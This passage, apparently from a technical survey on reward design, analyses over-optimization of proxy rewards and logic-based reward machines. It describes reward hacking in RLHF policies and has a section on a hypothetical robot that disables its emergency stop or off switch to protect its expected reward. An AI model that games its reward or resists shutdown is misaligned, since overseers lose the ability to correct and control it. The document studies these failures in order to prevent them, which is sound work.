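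The paper also shows that a weaker assumption, that the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of V, isn't enough. In the counterexample, V follows a standard normal distribution. The error is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 where V lies between −1 and 1, and zero elsewhere. Selecting for a very high total of V and error then mostly selects mediocre outputs with lucky errors. The paper gives the limit of the average V as 0, while a direct calculation gives 1, the upper edge of the noisy range. In either case, the average V stops improving however hard one selects.

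### The size of the bound

A bounded reward cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense, so Theorem 1 does not apply to it. This is limited reassurance, because almost every reward implemented on a computer is bounded. Kwa and colleagues point out that a model with a finite context window has only finitely many inputs, so its reward has a largest value. They call a reward effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and its distribution resembles a heavy-tailed one over that range.

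How much a bound limits over-optimization therefore depends on its size relative to ordinary differences in reward. A bound of a million still allows the gain of 1,000 in the example above, while a bound of 1 allows a gain of only 0.001. Rescaling the reward doesn't change this ratio. An auditor needs to know both the bound and the spread of rewards on typical behaviour.

Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in the reward models they measured. Starling 7B-alpha's rewards for 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normally distributed, as did a 1.4-billion-parameter model's rewards for 30,000 sequences of random tokens. Starling's rewards for random tokens were harder to classify.

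Random samples rarely reach the extremes, so an adversarial search also looked for high-scoring sequences. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, and Llama would produce it with a probability of about e⁻¹³⁴⁰. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence from Llama of about 13 nats and raise the average reward by about 0.02. But the search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences, and light-tailed rewards suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

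### Squashing each reward or squashing the average

A sigmoid protects against catastrophic Goodhart only if the designers apply it to each output's reward. Suppose they apply it to the average reward instead and maximise

$$\sigma(\mathbb{E}[U]) - \beta D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

If the policy uses the exploit whose reward is a million once in every thousand outputs, its average reward is about 1,000. The sigmoid of 1,000 is practically 1, so the first term can hardly increase any further. The policy can then improve its score only by moving back towards π0, and its other outputs stay as they were before training. Kwa and colleagues conclude that, with heavy-tailed error, every near-optimal policy for this objective has about the same intended reward as π0.

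If the designers squash each reward before averaging, the exploit contributes at most 0.001 at that frequency. Both versions contain a sigmoid and produce a number between 0 and 1, so an auditor has to check the order of operations in the training code.

Kwa and colleagues also worry about programs that adjust β to hold the divergence at a target. Using a toy model, they argue informally that once the proxy reward is high, the easiest way to raise it further is to make rare exploits more severe and let the quality of ordinary answers drop.

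### Rényi regularization

Another way to deal with rare exploits is to change the penalty. The Rényi divergence of order α, for α above 1, is

$$D_\alpha(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \frac{1}{\alpha - 1} \ln \sum_y \pi_0(y) \left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The Rényi divergence of order α approaches the KL divergence as α goes to 1, and higher orders give more weight to large probability ratios between the two policies. In the running example, where the exploit becomes a thousand times more likely, the KL divergence is 0.006 nats and the Rényi divergence of order 2 is 0.69 nats, more than a hundred times as large.

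Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, prove that a fixed Rényi budget limits how far the average proxy reward can rise. They assume that under π0 the probability of a reward at least t away from its mean is at most

$$2 e^{-(t/K)^\theta}$$

for some positive K and θ. A value of θ below 1 allows tails heavier than exponential. The limit grows with the divergence raised to the power 1/θ, so heavier tails weaken it. It also contains constants that remain when the divergence is zero, which makes it loose for small changes. And the assumption excludes power laws, such as the 1/x³ tail above.

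For order 2, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a simpler limit that needs only a finite variance. If s is the standard deviation of the reward under π0, then

$$\left|\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r]\right| \le s \sqrt{e^{D_2} - 1}$$

An exploit that earns a reward of one million and occurs once in a million outputs gives s ≈ 1,000. Limiting the Rényi divergence to 0.006 nats then caps the rise in average reward at about 78, whereas the same limit on KL divergence allows a rise of about 1,000. This inequality covers the 1/x³ tail and goes to zero with the divergence. Like the theorem of Zhang and colleagues, it limits the proxy reward but does not establish what happens to the intended reward.

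The two penalties also lead to different policies. Under the KL penalty, the best policy weights outputs exponentially in their reward, while under the order-2 penalty the weight is zero below a threshold and grows linearly above it. With a KL coefficient of 1 and a threshold of 0, an output with reward 20 gets about 22,000 times the weight of one with reward 10 under the KL penalty, but only twice the weight under the order-2 penalty.

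Zhang and colleagues tested this on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. They made the tails heavier by raising the size of each reward to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, and used a stronger reward model in place of the intended reward. Under KL, the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from π0. With orders from 2 to 10, it usually rose and levelled off. They saw the same contrast when they trained a policy to find nonsense token sequences that a reward model scores highly.

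These results are encouraging, but the comparison is not quite even. All runs used the same penalty weight, and higher-order Rényi divergence is never smaller than KL divergence, so the Rényi runs penalized any given change at least as strongly, which may explain some of the benefit. The stand-in for the intended reward was also a learned model with its own errors.

### A limit from Pinsker's inequality

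A bound gives a general guarantee about the difference between proxy and intended reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) derives this guarantee from a standard inequality. Let e(y) be the proxy reward of output y minus its intended reward, and suppose that e always lies in an interval of width M. The proxy gap g(π) is the average of e under the policy π, which measures how much the proxy overrates that policy.

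The derivation has two steps. The total variation distance TV between two policies is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of outputs. Turning π0 into π means moving a share TV of the probability from some outputs to others, and each move changes e by at most M, so the gap changes by at most M · TV. Pinsker's inequality says that TV is at most √(D/2), where D is the KL divergence. Together:

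$$|g(\pi) - g(\pi_0)| \le M \sqrt{\frac{D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)}{2}}$$

If both rewards lie between 0 and 1, the error lies between −1 and 1, and M is at most 2. At 0.02 nats, the gap can change by at most 0.2. At 2 nats the limit reaches 2, the full width of the interval, so from there on it rules nothing out. If the proxy is right on average under π0, the limit rules nothing out from 0.5 nats on, because it reaches 1 there and the gap can never exceed 1.

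With M = 2, this bound can never certify an improvement in the intended reward. That would require the proxy reward to rise by more than the gap can change, but the same inequality limits the rise of a proxy between 0 and 1 to √(D/2), which is half the possible change in the gap. The inequality also limits any fall in the intended reward to √(D/2), or 0.1 at 0.02 nats, but this follows from the range of the intended reward alone and would hold even if the proxy were unbounded.

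Guaranteeing that the intended reward improves requires a tighter bound on the proxy's error. If the proxy were always within 0.1 of the intended reward, M would be 0.2. At 0.02 nats, a rise of 0.1 in the proxy would guarantee a rise of at least 0.08 in the intended reward. But an auditor can't confirm this error bound without knowing the intended reward.

For the robot, the inequality applies to whole runs. Returns lie between 0 and 100, so M is 200. The divergence adds up over the steps of a run. At an average of 0.0001 nats per step, it reaches 0.02 nats after 200 steps, so the gap between the proxy and intended returns can change by up to 20.

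In practice, policies move much further than 2 nats. A simple method called best-of-n draws n outputs from π0 and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Its KL divergence is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, a result that Wahi also uses. With both rewards between 0 and 1, this gives:

| Candidates | KL divergence, at most (nats) | Limit on the change in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
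| 16 | 1.84 | 1.92 |
| 20 | 2.05 | none |
| 8,192 | 8.01 | none |

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) selected from up to 8,192 answers per prompt. In their theory, the useful divergence grows with the logarithm of the number of human comparisons behind the reward model. That logarithm is 12.6 for their largest data set, which has 300,000 comparisons. Although their experiments used selection and reweighting of sampled answers rather than reinforcement learning, and their rewards had no fixed bound, the results suggest that much of the benefit of optimization occurs at divergences where Pinsker's inequality gives no useful bound.

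### A bounded reward that gets over-optimized

Wahi gives a small example in which all rewards lie between 0 and 1. A system can produce five outputs:

| Output | Probability under π0 | Intended reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The proxy is fairly accurate on the common outputs and badly wrong on the two rare ones. Without selection, the average intended reward is 0.31. Choosing the best of 8 candidates raises it to 0.68 and the proxy to 0.78. With 256 candidates, the proxy reaches 0.98, but the intended reward falls to 0.18, and with 4,096 it falls to 0.10. Pass/fail scores, which can only be 0 or 1, can have the same problem.

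Over-optimization can also happen without a rare exploit. Wahi's second proxy gives a reward of 0.90 to output a, which is worthless and makes up half of all outputs before selection. Best-of-n then lowers the intended reward from the start, because it makes output a more common.

### Preference as Reward

The evidence that bounds help in practice is better than these theorems might suggest. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* tests the sigmoid with a reference response described earlier, under the name Preference as Reward (PAR). For a response with score r and reference responses with scores r₁ to r_k, the reward is

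$$r_{\mathrm{PAR}} = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \sigma(r - r_i)$$

The main experiment used Gemma2-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, and a reward model that picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test pairs. Training used PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that also trains a second network, the critic, to predict returns. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, then compared each trained model's answers with those of the model before reinforcement learning. The win rates below correct for answer length, and 50% means no change.

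| Reward used in training | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Unshaped | 0.1 |
| Clip (running mean ± one standard deviation) | 0.0 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6 |
| Average of five reward models' weights | 60.7 |
| Minmax (running minimum and maximum) | 67.0 |
| PAR | 70.8 |

Clip bounds the reward at each moment but not over the whole of training, because its limits depend on the mean and standard deviation of recent rewards and rise as the policy finds higher-scoring outputs. Its failure is therefore not evidence against global bounds. Log-sigmoid rewards have an upper limit of 0 and no lower limit. Minmax always gives values between 0 and 1, though it can give the same raw score different values at different times.

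In a separate test, a fixed ceiling on the raw reward reduced reward hacking, and a lower ceiling reduced it more, which fits the conclusion that the size of a bound matters. Other results show that the size of the bound isn't enough on its own. A plain sigmoid of the score has the same range as PAR but did much worse. A sigmoid shifted right, so that it rises late and saturates abruptly, led to reward hacking later in training. Averaging the weights of five reward models, which sets no bound, still gave 60.7%.

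PAR does not eliminate over-optimization. With Llama 3.1 8B and GRPO, which uses no critic, PAR's proxy reward kept rising while its win rate fell to about 62%, compared with 52% for the unshaped reward. With Qwen3-4B and the same algorithm, the unshaped reward did slightly better, at 84% against 81%. The paper acknowledges that PAR does little to improve the best checkpoint of a run. Its main advantage is that performance stays high for longer, so it matters less when training stops. In a check on 200 examples, two of the paper's authors preferred PAR's answers about as often as the automatic judge did.

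The paper explains the stability with a theorem. If the reward for every token is below 1 in absolute value, then the variance of the return is at most 1/(1 − γ)². The trouble is the premise. The reward for each token includes a KL term,

$$-\eta \ln \frac{\pi(y_t)}{\pi_0(y_t)}$$

and the last token also receives the PAR reward. The logarithm has no fixed limit, so the premise doesn't follow from the sigmoid. The paper says that it holds if η is small enough, but does not prove this for the value it uses, 0.005. Suppose the PAR reward is 0.99 and the trained policy gives the last token less than e⁻², or about 14%, of its probability under π0. The KL term then adds more than 0.01, and the total exceeds 1.

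Even where the theorem applies, its bound on the variance is loose. With γ = 0.999, the value used in the experiments, the bound is one million. Because PAR gives its reward only once, at the end, the reward's contribution to the return lies between 0 and 1, and its variance is at most 1/4 for any γ. The KL terms need a separate bound, which could come from, for example, setting a minimum probability that both policies give to each token.

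### Bounded rewards and extreme measures

People sometimes argue that an agent with a bounded reward has no motive for extreme measures, because it has nothing to gain after reaching the maximum. This argument holds for long-shot gambles. If no outcome is worth more than 1, a one-in-a-million chance of the best outcome is worth at most a millionth.

Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that an agent with a goal it can fully achieve would still have reason to continue, because it can never be entirely sure that it has succeeded. An AI told to make exactly one million paperclips, for example, might keep counting them and building equipment to check the count. Even with a bounded reward, an agent that maximises expected reward takes any measure that raises the probability of success, even slightly, unless something else outweighs the gain.

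Suppose the warehouse robot gets a reward of 1 for a delivery and delivers in 99% of runs. In the remaining runs, somebody presses the emergency stop. Disabling the stop would raise the success rate to 99.9%, so a robot that only maximises expected reward disables it if doing so takes no extra time. If it takes one extra step, a discount factor of 0.99 reduces the value of disabling the stop to 0.99 × 0.999, or about 0.989. This is less than the 0.99 the robot expects otherwise, so it leaves the stop alone.

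The robot has a stronger motive to disable its off switch if it receives a reward of 1 at every step while it runs. With a 0.1% chance per step that somebody switches it off for good, its expected return is about 91 instead of 100. Even though no step's reward exceeds 1, the robot would increase its expected return by giving up eight steps of reward to disable the switch.

One reply is to build a satisficing agent, which accepts any plan whose expected reward is high enough. Bostrom objects that extreme plans also pass the threshold, and nothing makes the agent choose a mild one. Kwa and colleagues analyse a version that picks at random among π0's outputs above a threshold. When the errors are independent of quality and have much heavier tails, raising the threshold eventually brings the average intended reward back to that of π0. A modest threshold avoids this, but designers would have to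 know which thresholds are too high.

Jessica Taylor proposed a more precise version in *Quantilizers* (2016). A quantilizer ranks the behaviour of π0 by proxy reward and picks at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.01, no behaviour becomes more than 100 times as likely as under π0, so the expected harm is at most 100 times π0's for any non-negative measure of harm. An exploit with a probability of one in a million under π0 can reach at most one in 10,000. The quantilizer's KL divergence from π0 is at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats, but a KL limit of 4.6 nats alone would allow that exploit in about 38% of outputs. The guarantee comes from limiting the ratio of probabilities, which is equivalent to limiting the Rényi divergence of infinite order.

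A quantilizer's safety depends on π0, however. If π0 cuts through the people zone in 1% of runs and the proxy ranks those runs highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 cuts through it in every run.

Penalizing the agent for effort is the response that uses the bound most. A robot that already delivers in 99% of runs can gain at most 0.01 from any further measure, so a penalty of 0.02 is enough to deter it. With an unbounded reward, no fixed penalty would be enough. But the penalty has to apply to harmful measures, and these often take little effort. Disabling a sensor may take one command, and the route through the people zone takes 20 steps, while the detour takes 60.

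## Temporal-logic formulas and how they become rewards

A bound limits the reward for each step, but designers can't use it to require that the robot never enter the people zone. As the delivery example showed, the route through the zone can still be the best one even when the reward inside the zone is 0. To change that, the reward has to depend on what happened earlier in the run. Temporal logic is a language for stating such requirements, and designers can translate its formulas into rewards.

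### Propositions, labels and operators

Formulas refer to propositions, basic statements that are true or false at each step. The robot needs two: p, "the robot is in the people zone", and d, "the parcel is on its shelf". A labelling function takes a state and returns the set of propositions that hold there. This turns a run into a trace, a sequence of such sets. A short run that crosses the zone and then delivers might have the trace

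$$\emptyset,\ \emptyset,\ \{p\},\ \emptyset,\ \{d\}$$

Whether a run satisfies the formula depends only on this trace. If the robot bumps into someone outside the marked zone, the label is ∅, the same as for an empty corridor. The labelling function is often a learned classifier, and its mistakes change which runs are rewarded.

Linear temporal logic (LTL) combines propositions with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and operators about time:

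| Operator | Name | Holds at a step if |
|---|---|---|
| X a | next | a holds at the next step |
| F a | eventually | a holds at this step or a later one |
| G a | always | a holds at this step and all later ones |
| a U b | until | b holds now or later, and a holds at every step before that |

The robot's task, "always not in the people zone, and eventually delivered", becomes

$$\varphi = G\,\neg p \,\wedge\, F\,d$$

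Jothimurugan and colleagues use a formula of the same form for their warehouse robot. They also explain why an ordinary reward r(s, a) can't express some tasks that are easy to write in logic. If a robot has to drive to a target and back, the right reward at a point along the way depends on which leg the robot is on, but r(s, a) depends only on the current state and action. The parcel robot has a similar problem, because it can end a delivery in the same state whether it trespassed or took the detour.

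### Safety, guarantee and finite-horizon formulas

Formulas differ in how much of a run an observer must see to judge them. G ¬p is a safety formula because any violation shows up after finitely many steps and cannot be undone later. F d is a guarantee formula, a technical term unrelated to structural guarantees. Once the parcel arrives, F d holds whatever follows, but on an endless run an observer who has seen only finitely many steps without a delivery can never conclude that F d is false. "The parcel arrives within 60 steps" is a finite-horizon formula because the first 60 steps always determine whether it holds. The robot's whole task combines a safety formula with a guarantee formula and belongs to neither class.

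An auditor can sometimes recognise a safety formula just by reading it. A formula passes the test in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) if it contains no "until" and negation appears only directly in front of propositions. "Eventually" fails because it abbreviates "true until".

Training runs end, so many researchers use LTLf, a version of LTL for finite traces. In LTLf, "eventually d" is false if d has not happened by the last step. Some formulas change meaning in ways a designer might not expect. On an endless run, "always eventually at the charging dock" requires the robot to keep returning to the dock. On a finite run, it holds exactly when the robot is at the dock on the last step, so a robot that stays away until then satisfies it.

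### From the formula to an automaton

The translation starts by turning the formula into a finite automaton, a machine with a few states that reads one label per step. One way to build it is formula progression, which Roy and Huang (2026) use in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*. After each label, one replaces the formula with whatever the rest of the run still has to satisfy. For G ¬p ∧ F d, this works as follows:

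- If the label is ∅, the requirement stays the same.
- If the label is {d}, the robot has met F d, and only G ¬p remains.
- If the label contains p, the requirement becomes "false", since nothing can undo the violation.

From G ¬p, the next label leads either back to G ¬p or to "false". Only three requirements can occur, and they become the automaton's states Working, Delivered and Violated. A finite run satisfies the formula if it ends in Delivered. For longer formulas, the number of states can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula in the worst case.

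The next step joins the automaton to the environment by making the agent's state a pair (s, u) of the robot's state s and the automaton's state u. When the robot moves from s to s′, the labelling function computes the label of s′, and the automaton moves from u to the state u′ that this label determines. A warehouse model with 10,000 states grows to at most 30,000 pairs. The same spot on the floor now corresponds to different states depending on whether the robot has trespassed, so a policy that takes the pair as input needs no further memory.

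Finally, the designer attaches rewards to the automaton's transitions. The result is a reward machine. For the robot, with a run that ends at delivery, the complete machine is:

| Current state | Label of the new state | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | ∅ | Working | 0 |
| Working | {d} | Delivered | 1 |
| Working | {p} or {p, d} | Violated | 0 |
| Violated | any | Violated | 0 |

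Suppose the short route passes through the people zone on steps 8 to 12 and delivers on step 20, while the detour avoids the zone and delivers on step 60. The machine processes the two traces like this:

| Route | Steps | Label | State afterwards | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1–7 | ∅ | Working | 0 |
| Short | 8–12 | {p} | Violated | 0 |
| Short | 13–19 | ∅ | Violated | 0 |
| Short | 20 | {d} | Violated | 0 |
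| Detour | 1–59 | ∅ | Working | 0 |
| Detour | 60 | {d} | Delivered | 1 |

The short route now has a return of 0 and the detour a return of 0.99⁶⁰, or about 0.55. Without the automaton, the short route had the higher return, 0.82. The machine also has a tight global bound. The return lies between 0 and 1 instead of between 0 and 100, because every reward is 0 or 1 and at most one step per run earns a 1.

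The machine in the table gives a run that violates the formula the same return as one in which the robot stands still. If boxes block the detour, the robot can't earn any reward while obeying the formula, so it has no reason to stay out of the zone. A negative reward for entering Violated would give it a reason. The machine also relies on the run ending at delivery. If the run continued, the robot could collect its reward and then drive through the zone, and the machine would have rewarded a run that violates the formula. Jothimurugan and colleagues describe a reward that avoids this problem by giving 1 after a fixed number of steps H if the run satisfies the formula, and 0 otherwise, but the agent then gets no feedback until the end. Whether the best policy for such a reward is also the one most likely to satisfy the formula depends on the class of formula and the discount factor.

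### Reward machines in general

*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte and Klassen, 2020) presents these machines as a way to show the agent how its reward works. Most learning algorithms treat the reward as a black box. An agent that knows the machine can break the task into stages. After a single move, it can also work out which reward and next state the machine would have produced from each machine state, and learn from all of these counterfactual outcomes. In the experiments, agents using these methods needed less experience and learned better policies.

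*Counting Reward Automata* (2023) gives the general definition, in which each state of the machine supplies a reward function of s, a and s′ instead of a single number. One of these functions may be a neural network, so the machine can include a learned reward.

Reward machines can express any pattern that a finite automaton can recognise, including loops, sequences and conditions. This makes them more expressive than LTLf. For example, a machine with two states can reward every second delivery, but no LTLf formula can distinguish an even number of deliveries from an odd one. A finite machine can't count without limit, so it can't check that a robot delivered exactly as many parcels as it picked up if the number of parcels has no upper limit. Automata with counters remove this restriction.

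### Robustness as a margin of satisfaction

The robot's reward machine gives no signal until the first legal delivery, which a robot that moves at random may never make. A quantitative reading of the formula replaces true and false with a number that measures by how much a run satisfies or violates it. Signal temporal logic (STL) does this for real-valued measurements such as distances. Its basic statements are inequalities, and its operators can carry time limits, as in "eventually within 15 seconds". The robustness value ρ follows from a few rules:

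- For x > c, the robustness is x − c.
- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the minimum, and "or" takes the maximum.
- "Always" takes the minimum over time, and "eventually" takes the maximum over time.

The run satisfies the formula if ρ is positive and violates it if ρ is negative. If ρ is zero, its sign does not determine whether the run satisfies the formula.

Let z be the robot's distance from the people zone in metres, negative inside it, and let y be its distance from the shelf. Suppose a delivery counts once y is below 0.5. The task becomes G(z > 0) ∧ F(0.5 − y > 0). Consider a run of four steps:

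| Step | z | y | 0.5 − y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 12.0 | −11.5 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 7.0 | −6.5 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 3.0 | −2.5 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

"Always outside the zone" has robustness 0.4, the smallest z, and "eventually at the shelf" has robustness 0.3, the largest value in the last column. The formula's robustness is the smaller of the two, 0.3, which is positive, so the run satisfies the formula. If the robot had gone 10 centimetres into the zone at step 3, the formula's robustness would be −0.1.

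Robustness has no global bound by itself. A robot that never gets closer than 40 metres to the shelf has a robustness of −39.5, and a larger warehouse allows even lower values. Robustness also depends on the units. If the software measured the distance to the shelf in centimetres, the delivery margin would be 30 instead of 0.3, and the robustness of the whole run would be 0.4.

Designers can solve both problems by normalising each inequality's margin before combining them. Clipping every margin at ±5 metres and dividing by 5 puts it between −1 and 1. Minimum, maximum and a change of sign all keep numbers in that range, so the robustness of any formula built from these inequalities also lies between −1 and 1. To confirm this bound, an auditor only has to check the inequalities, however long the formula is. The example run then has a robustness of 0.06. The sign still shows whether the run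 satisfies the formula, but clipping removes the differences between margins beyond 5 metres.

Li, Vasile and Belta (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, used robustness directly as a reward, given at the end of each run. In simulation, a three-joint robot arm had to reach a goal while avoiding obstacles, and in a harder task it had to visit three goals in a fixed order. On the easier task, a carefully tuned distance-based reward did about as well as robustness. On the harder one, robustness did considerably better, and a reward given only for discrete events failed to produce a useful policy. They also trained a real robot to put bread in a toaster, using 80 rounds of ten runs each, after rescaling the gripper's measurements to match the others. However, they compared all policies by robustness, which favours the policies trained on it.

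### Smoother versions of robustness

The minimum hides most of what happens in a run. In the four-step example, the robot could stay two metres away from people instead of 0.4 and the robustness would still be 0.3. Singh and Saha (2025), in *Reward Generation for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Formal Specifications*, call this the shadowing problem and replace the minimum with a smoother combination. For n values with sum S and largest difference δ, "and" becomes approximately

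$$\frac{S - \delta\,\mathrm{erf}(\mu\delta)}{n}$$

where erf is the Gaussian error function, which rises from 0 at zero towards 1, and μ controls the smoothing. For the values 1, 1 and 3, the minimum is 1, and the new rule with μ = 0.3 gives 1.26. The result always lies between the smallest and the largest value. That is not a global bound, because the values themselves may have no limit.

With this rule, a positive value no longer guarantees that the run satisfies the formula. Suppose one of three requirements fails by 0.1 and the other two hold with a margin of 1. The ordinary robustness is −0.1, but the smoother rule gives about +0.5. Singh and Saha argue that this is acceptable in a reward, because an agent can learn good behaviour even from a formula it cannot fully satisfy, and they report better controllers than with four other versions of robustness. The smoother rule may well be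 a good choice for training, but an auditor checking whether a run violated the formula still needs the ordinary version.

### Quantitative reward monitors

Another drawback of giving robustness as the reward at the end of a run is that the agent can't tell from its current position how close it came to the people zone earlier. *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani, 2020) addresses this with an automaton that has registers for storing real numbers. A register can hold the smallest clearance so far, for instance, and the policy receives it as input. The paper's tool, SPECTRL, builds the automaton from a specification and adds partial credit for subtasks. It learned policies that succeeded at least 97% of the time on each of the paper's benchmark tasks.

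Adalat and Belardinelli use registers to produce a reward at every step. Their labelling function gives each proposition a degree of truth between 0 and 1. "Not" turns a value v into 1 − v, and the other operators use minimum and maximum as in STL. Suppose the degree of "outside the people zone" is z/2, clipped to the range 0 to 1. The four-step run then has degrees 1, 0.6, 0.2 and 1, and the register for "always outside the zone" holds 1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The reward for this formula drops at the near miss and does not rise again.

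Their program builds this monitor from the formula piece by piece. They prove that the reward register always equals the value of the formula on the run so far, and that the monitor's size grows only linearly with the formula's. A designer can supply several formulas, and the total reward is their weighted sum. If the robot violates a safety formula, the monitor replaces all rewards for the rest of the run with a fixed value of zero or less.

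If all weights are positive and the labelling function stays between 0 and 1, the sum of the weights is a global upper bound on the reward at each step. In the paper's version of Cartpole, where an agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the formulas have weights 2 and 4, so the bound should be 6. But the printed label for reaching the goal is the cart's position divided by the goal position of 2. The track extends to 2.4, where the label is 1.2 and the reward can reach 6.4. Clipping the label at 1 would restore the bound.

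The definition of the joined environment also pairs the robot's state with the monitor's state but leaves out the registers. Two runs that pass the zone at different distances can therefore reach the same pair but get different rewards. The theorem that a policy needs only this pair as input holds only if the registers are added to the pair.

Adalat and Belardinelli tested the monitors in 12 simulated environments, with tabular Q-learning for small grids and PPO for continuous control. They compared the environment's hand-written reward, a true-or-false monitor and a quantitative monitor. The table gives average task completion during training, in percent, by a measure that the agents never saw:

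| Environment | Hand-written reward | True-or-false monitor | Quantitative monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 99.1 | 4.8 | 94.8 |
| Cartpole | 44.7 | 30.9 | 33.3 |
| Mountain Car | 39.8 | 37.0 | 42.3 |
| Pendulum | 74.4 | 45.0 | 72.1 |
| Frozen Lake | 58.9 | 62.2 | 59.0 |
| Cliff Walking | 85.3 | 84.4 | 85.0 |
| Taxi | 71.2 | 46.5 | 52.8 |
| Bipedal Walker | 16.8 | 7.4 | 14.4 |
| Lunar Lander | 57.5 | 43.4 | 45.6 |
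| Island Navigation | 96.8 | 76.4 | 76.7 |
| Conveyor Belt | 61.0 | 27.1 | 28.7 |
| Sokoban | 50.2 | 52.0 | 53.2 |

The quantitative monitor did better than the true-or-false monitor in every environment except Frozen Lake, but worse than the hand-written reward in nine environments. The gains were small on most grids, where straight-line distance is a poor guide because it ignores obstacles.

The largest gain was in Acrobot, but there the quantitative monitor also had a formula that rewarded speed, and its weight for reaching the goal was 50 instead of 10, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of quantitative values. In Cartpole, the completion measure is the average of the same two quantities that the quantitative monitor rewards, which probably helps that monitor. The results support using degrees of truth where a good measure of progress exists, but they don't show that a formula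 is a better source of reward than an experienced engineer.

### Learned rewards on a fixed automaton

So far, people have written the formula and nothing in the reward has been learned. The simplest way to add learning is to keep the automaton fixed and let a neural network supply some of the reward values. For the robot, a reward model trained on human comparisons could score each step in Working between 0 and 1, while the reward in Violated stays at 0. The auditor can then prove that, if the labels are right, the robot gets no reward after it enters the zone, whatever the network's weights are. The reward's ranking of different ways to drive outside the zone is only an estimate.

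This design doesn't enforce the delivery. As with the rescaled reward that gave 0.5 for an ordinary step, the robot can collect more reward by wandering outside the zone forever than by delivering. A stricter design gives no reward in Working and uses the network only on the transition to Delivered, where it scores the quality of the delivery between 0.5 and 1. A run then has a positive return exactly when its trace satisfies the formula, whatever the network's weights. However, the reward is sparse, because the robot again gets no signal before its first legal delivery.

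*Reward Learning using Structural Motifs in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses automata in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from examples of good behaviour. The automaton for its introductory example, delivering mail to an office, needs only two states, one before the robot has the mail and one after. With this structure, the learner does not have to discover that the task has stages.

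### Demonstrations ranked by a formula

Formulas can also be used to score the training data instead of the robot. *Sample-efficient and robust neurosymbolic learning from demonstrations* (Puranic, 2024) starts from human demonstrations and STL formulas that describe part of the task. The program computes the robustness of each demonstration, ranks the demonstrations by robustness, and infers a reward from the ranking. Imperfect demonstrations remain useful because their low rank also helps determine the reward. In environments with continuous states, a neural network extends the reward to states that no demonstration visited.

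Here the robustness of each demonstration is exact if the measurements are correct, but the reward everywhere else is an estimate. Puranic points out that a demonstration covers only one starting situation and that a policy learned from it may act unsafely in another. If no demonstration goes near the far end of the people zone, the network may assign a high reward there, even though the formula that ranked the demonstrations forbids entering the zone. Keeping the formula in the reward as well, through a fixed automaton, would apply this prohibition even where there are no demonstrations.

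### Formulas inferred from traces

When nobody can write the formula, a program can try to infer it from examples. Roy and Huang's learner keeps a list of all formulas up to a certain size that are consistent with the traces labelled so far. It picks two of these formulas, constructs a trace that satisfies one but not the other, and asks a teacher whether that behaviour is acceptable. Either answer eliminates at least one formula.

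They tested this on 36 target formulas, two of which have the same form as the robot's. When the learner compared all rival formulas, it found one equivalent to the target every time. After ten initial examples, it needed an average of 6.2 questions when any sequence of events was possible, and 2.5 when the environment limited which sequences could occur. However, the teacher was a program that, unlike a person, never made mistakes, and the search used a size limit set just above the true formula's size, which people don't know in advance.

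Agreement with all labelled examples is guaranteed. Finding the right formula is guaranteed only if it lies in the class the learner searches and the learner compares all rivals. Otherwise there is a statistical bound. If the final formula agrees with the teacher on P fresh random traces, then with confidence 1 − δ its error rate on such traces is at most

$$\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{P}$$

For 100 traces and 95% confidence, the limit is 3%. It applies to the distribution that produced the test traces, and training a robot changes that distribution.

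Traces from a single environment may also fail to distinguish two formulas. Suppose shelving blocked every entrance to the people zone in the warehouse that supplied the traces. "Eventually delivered" would then fit as well as the full formula, and asking about runs possible in that warehouse would not distinguish them. The difference would appear only after somebody moved the shelving. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024) addresses unreliable labels, where a learner required to fit every example may also fit the errors.

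### Reward machines written by language models

*ARM-FM* (2025) uses foundation models, large models trained on broad data, to write reward machines from a plain-language task description and an image of the environment. In a typical task, the agent must collect keys and open doors on the way to a goal, and the machine gives a small reward for each subgoal. Each state of the machine also has a text description. The policy receives a numerical encoding of that description, which lets it reuse a skill when a similar subgoal appears in another task.

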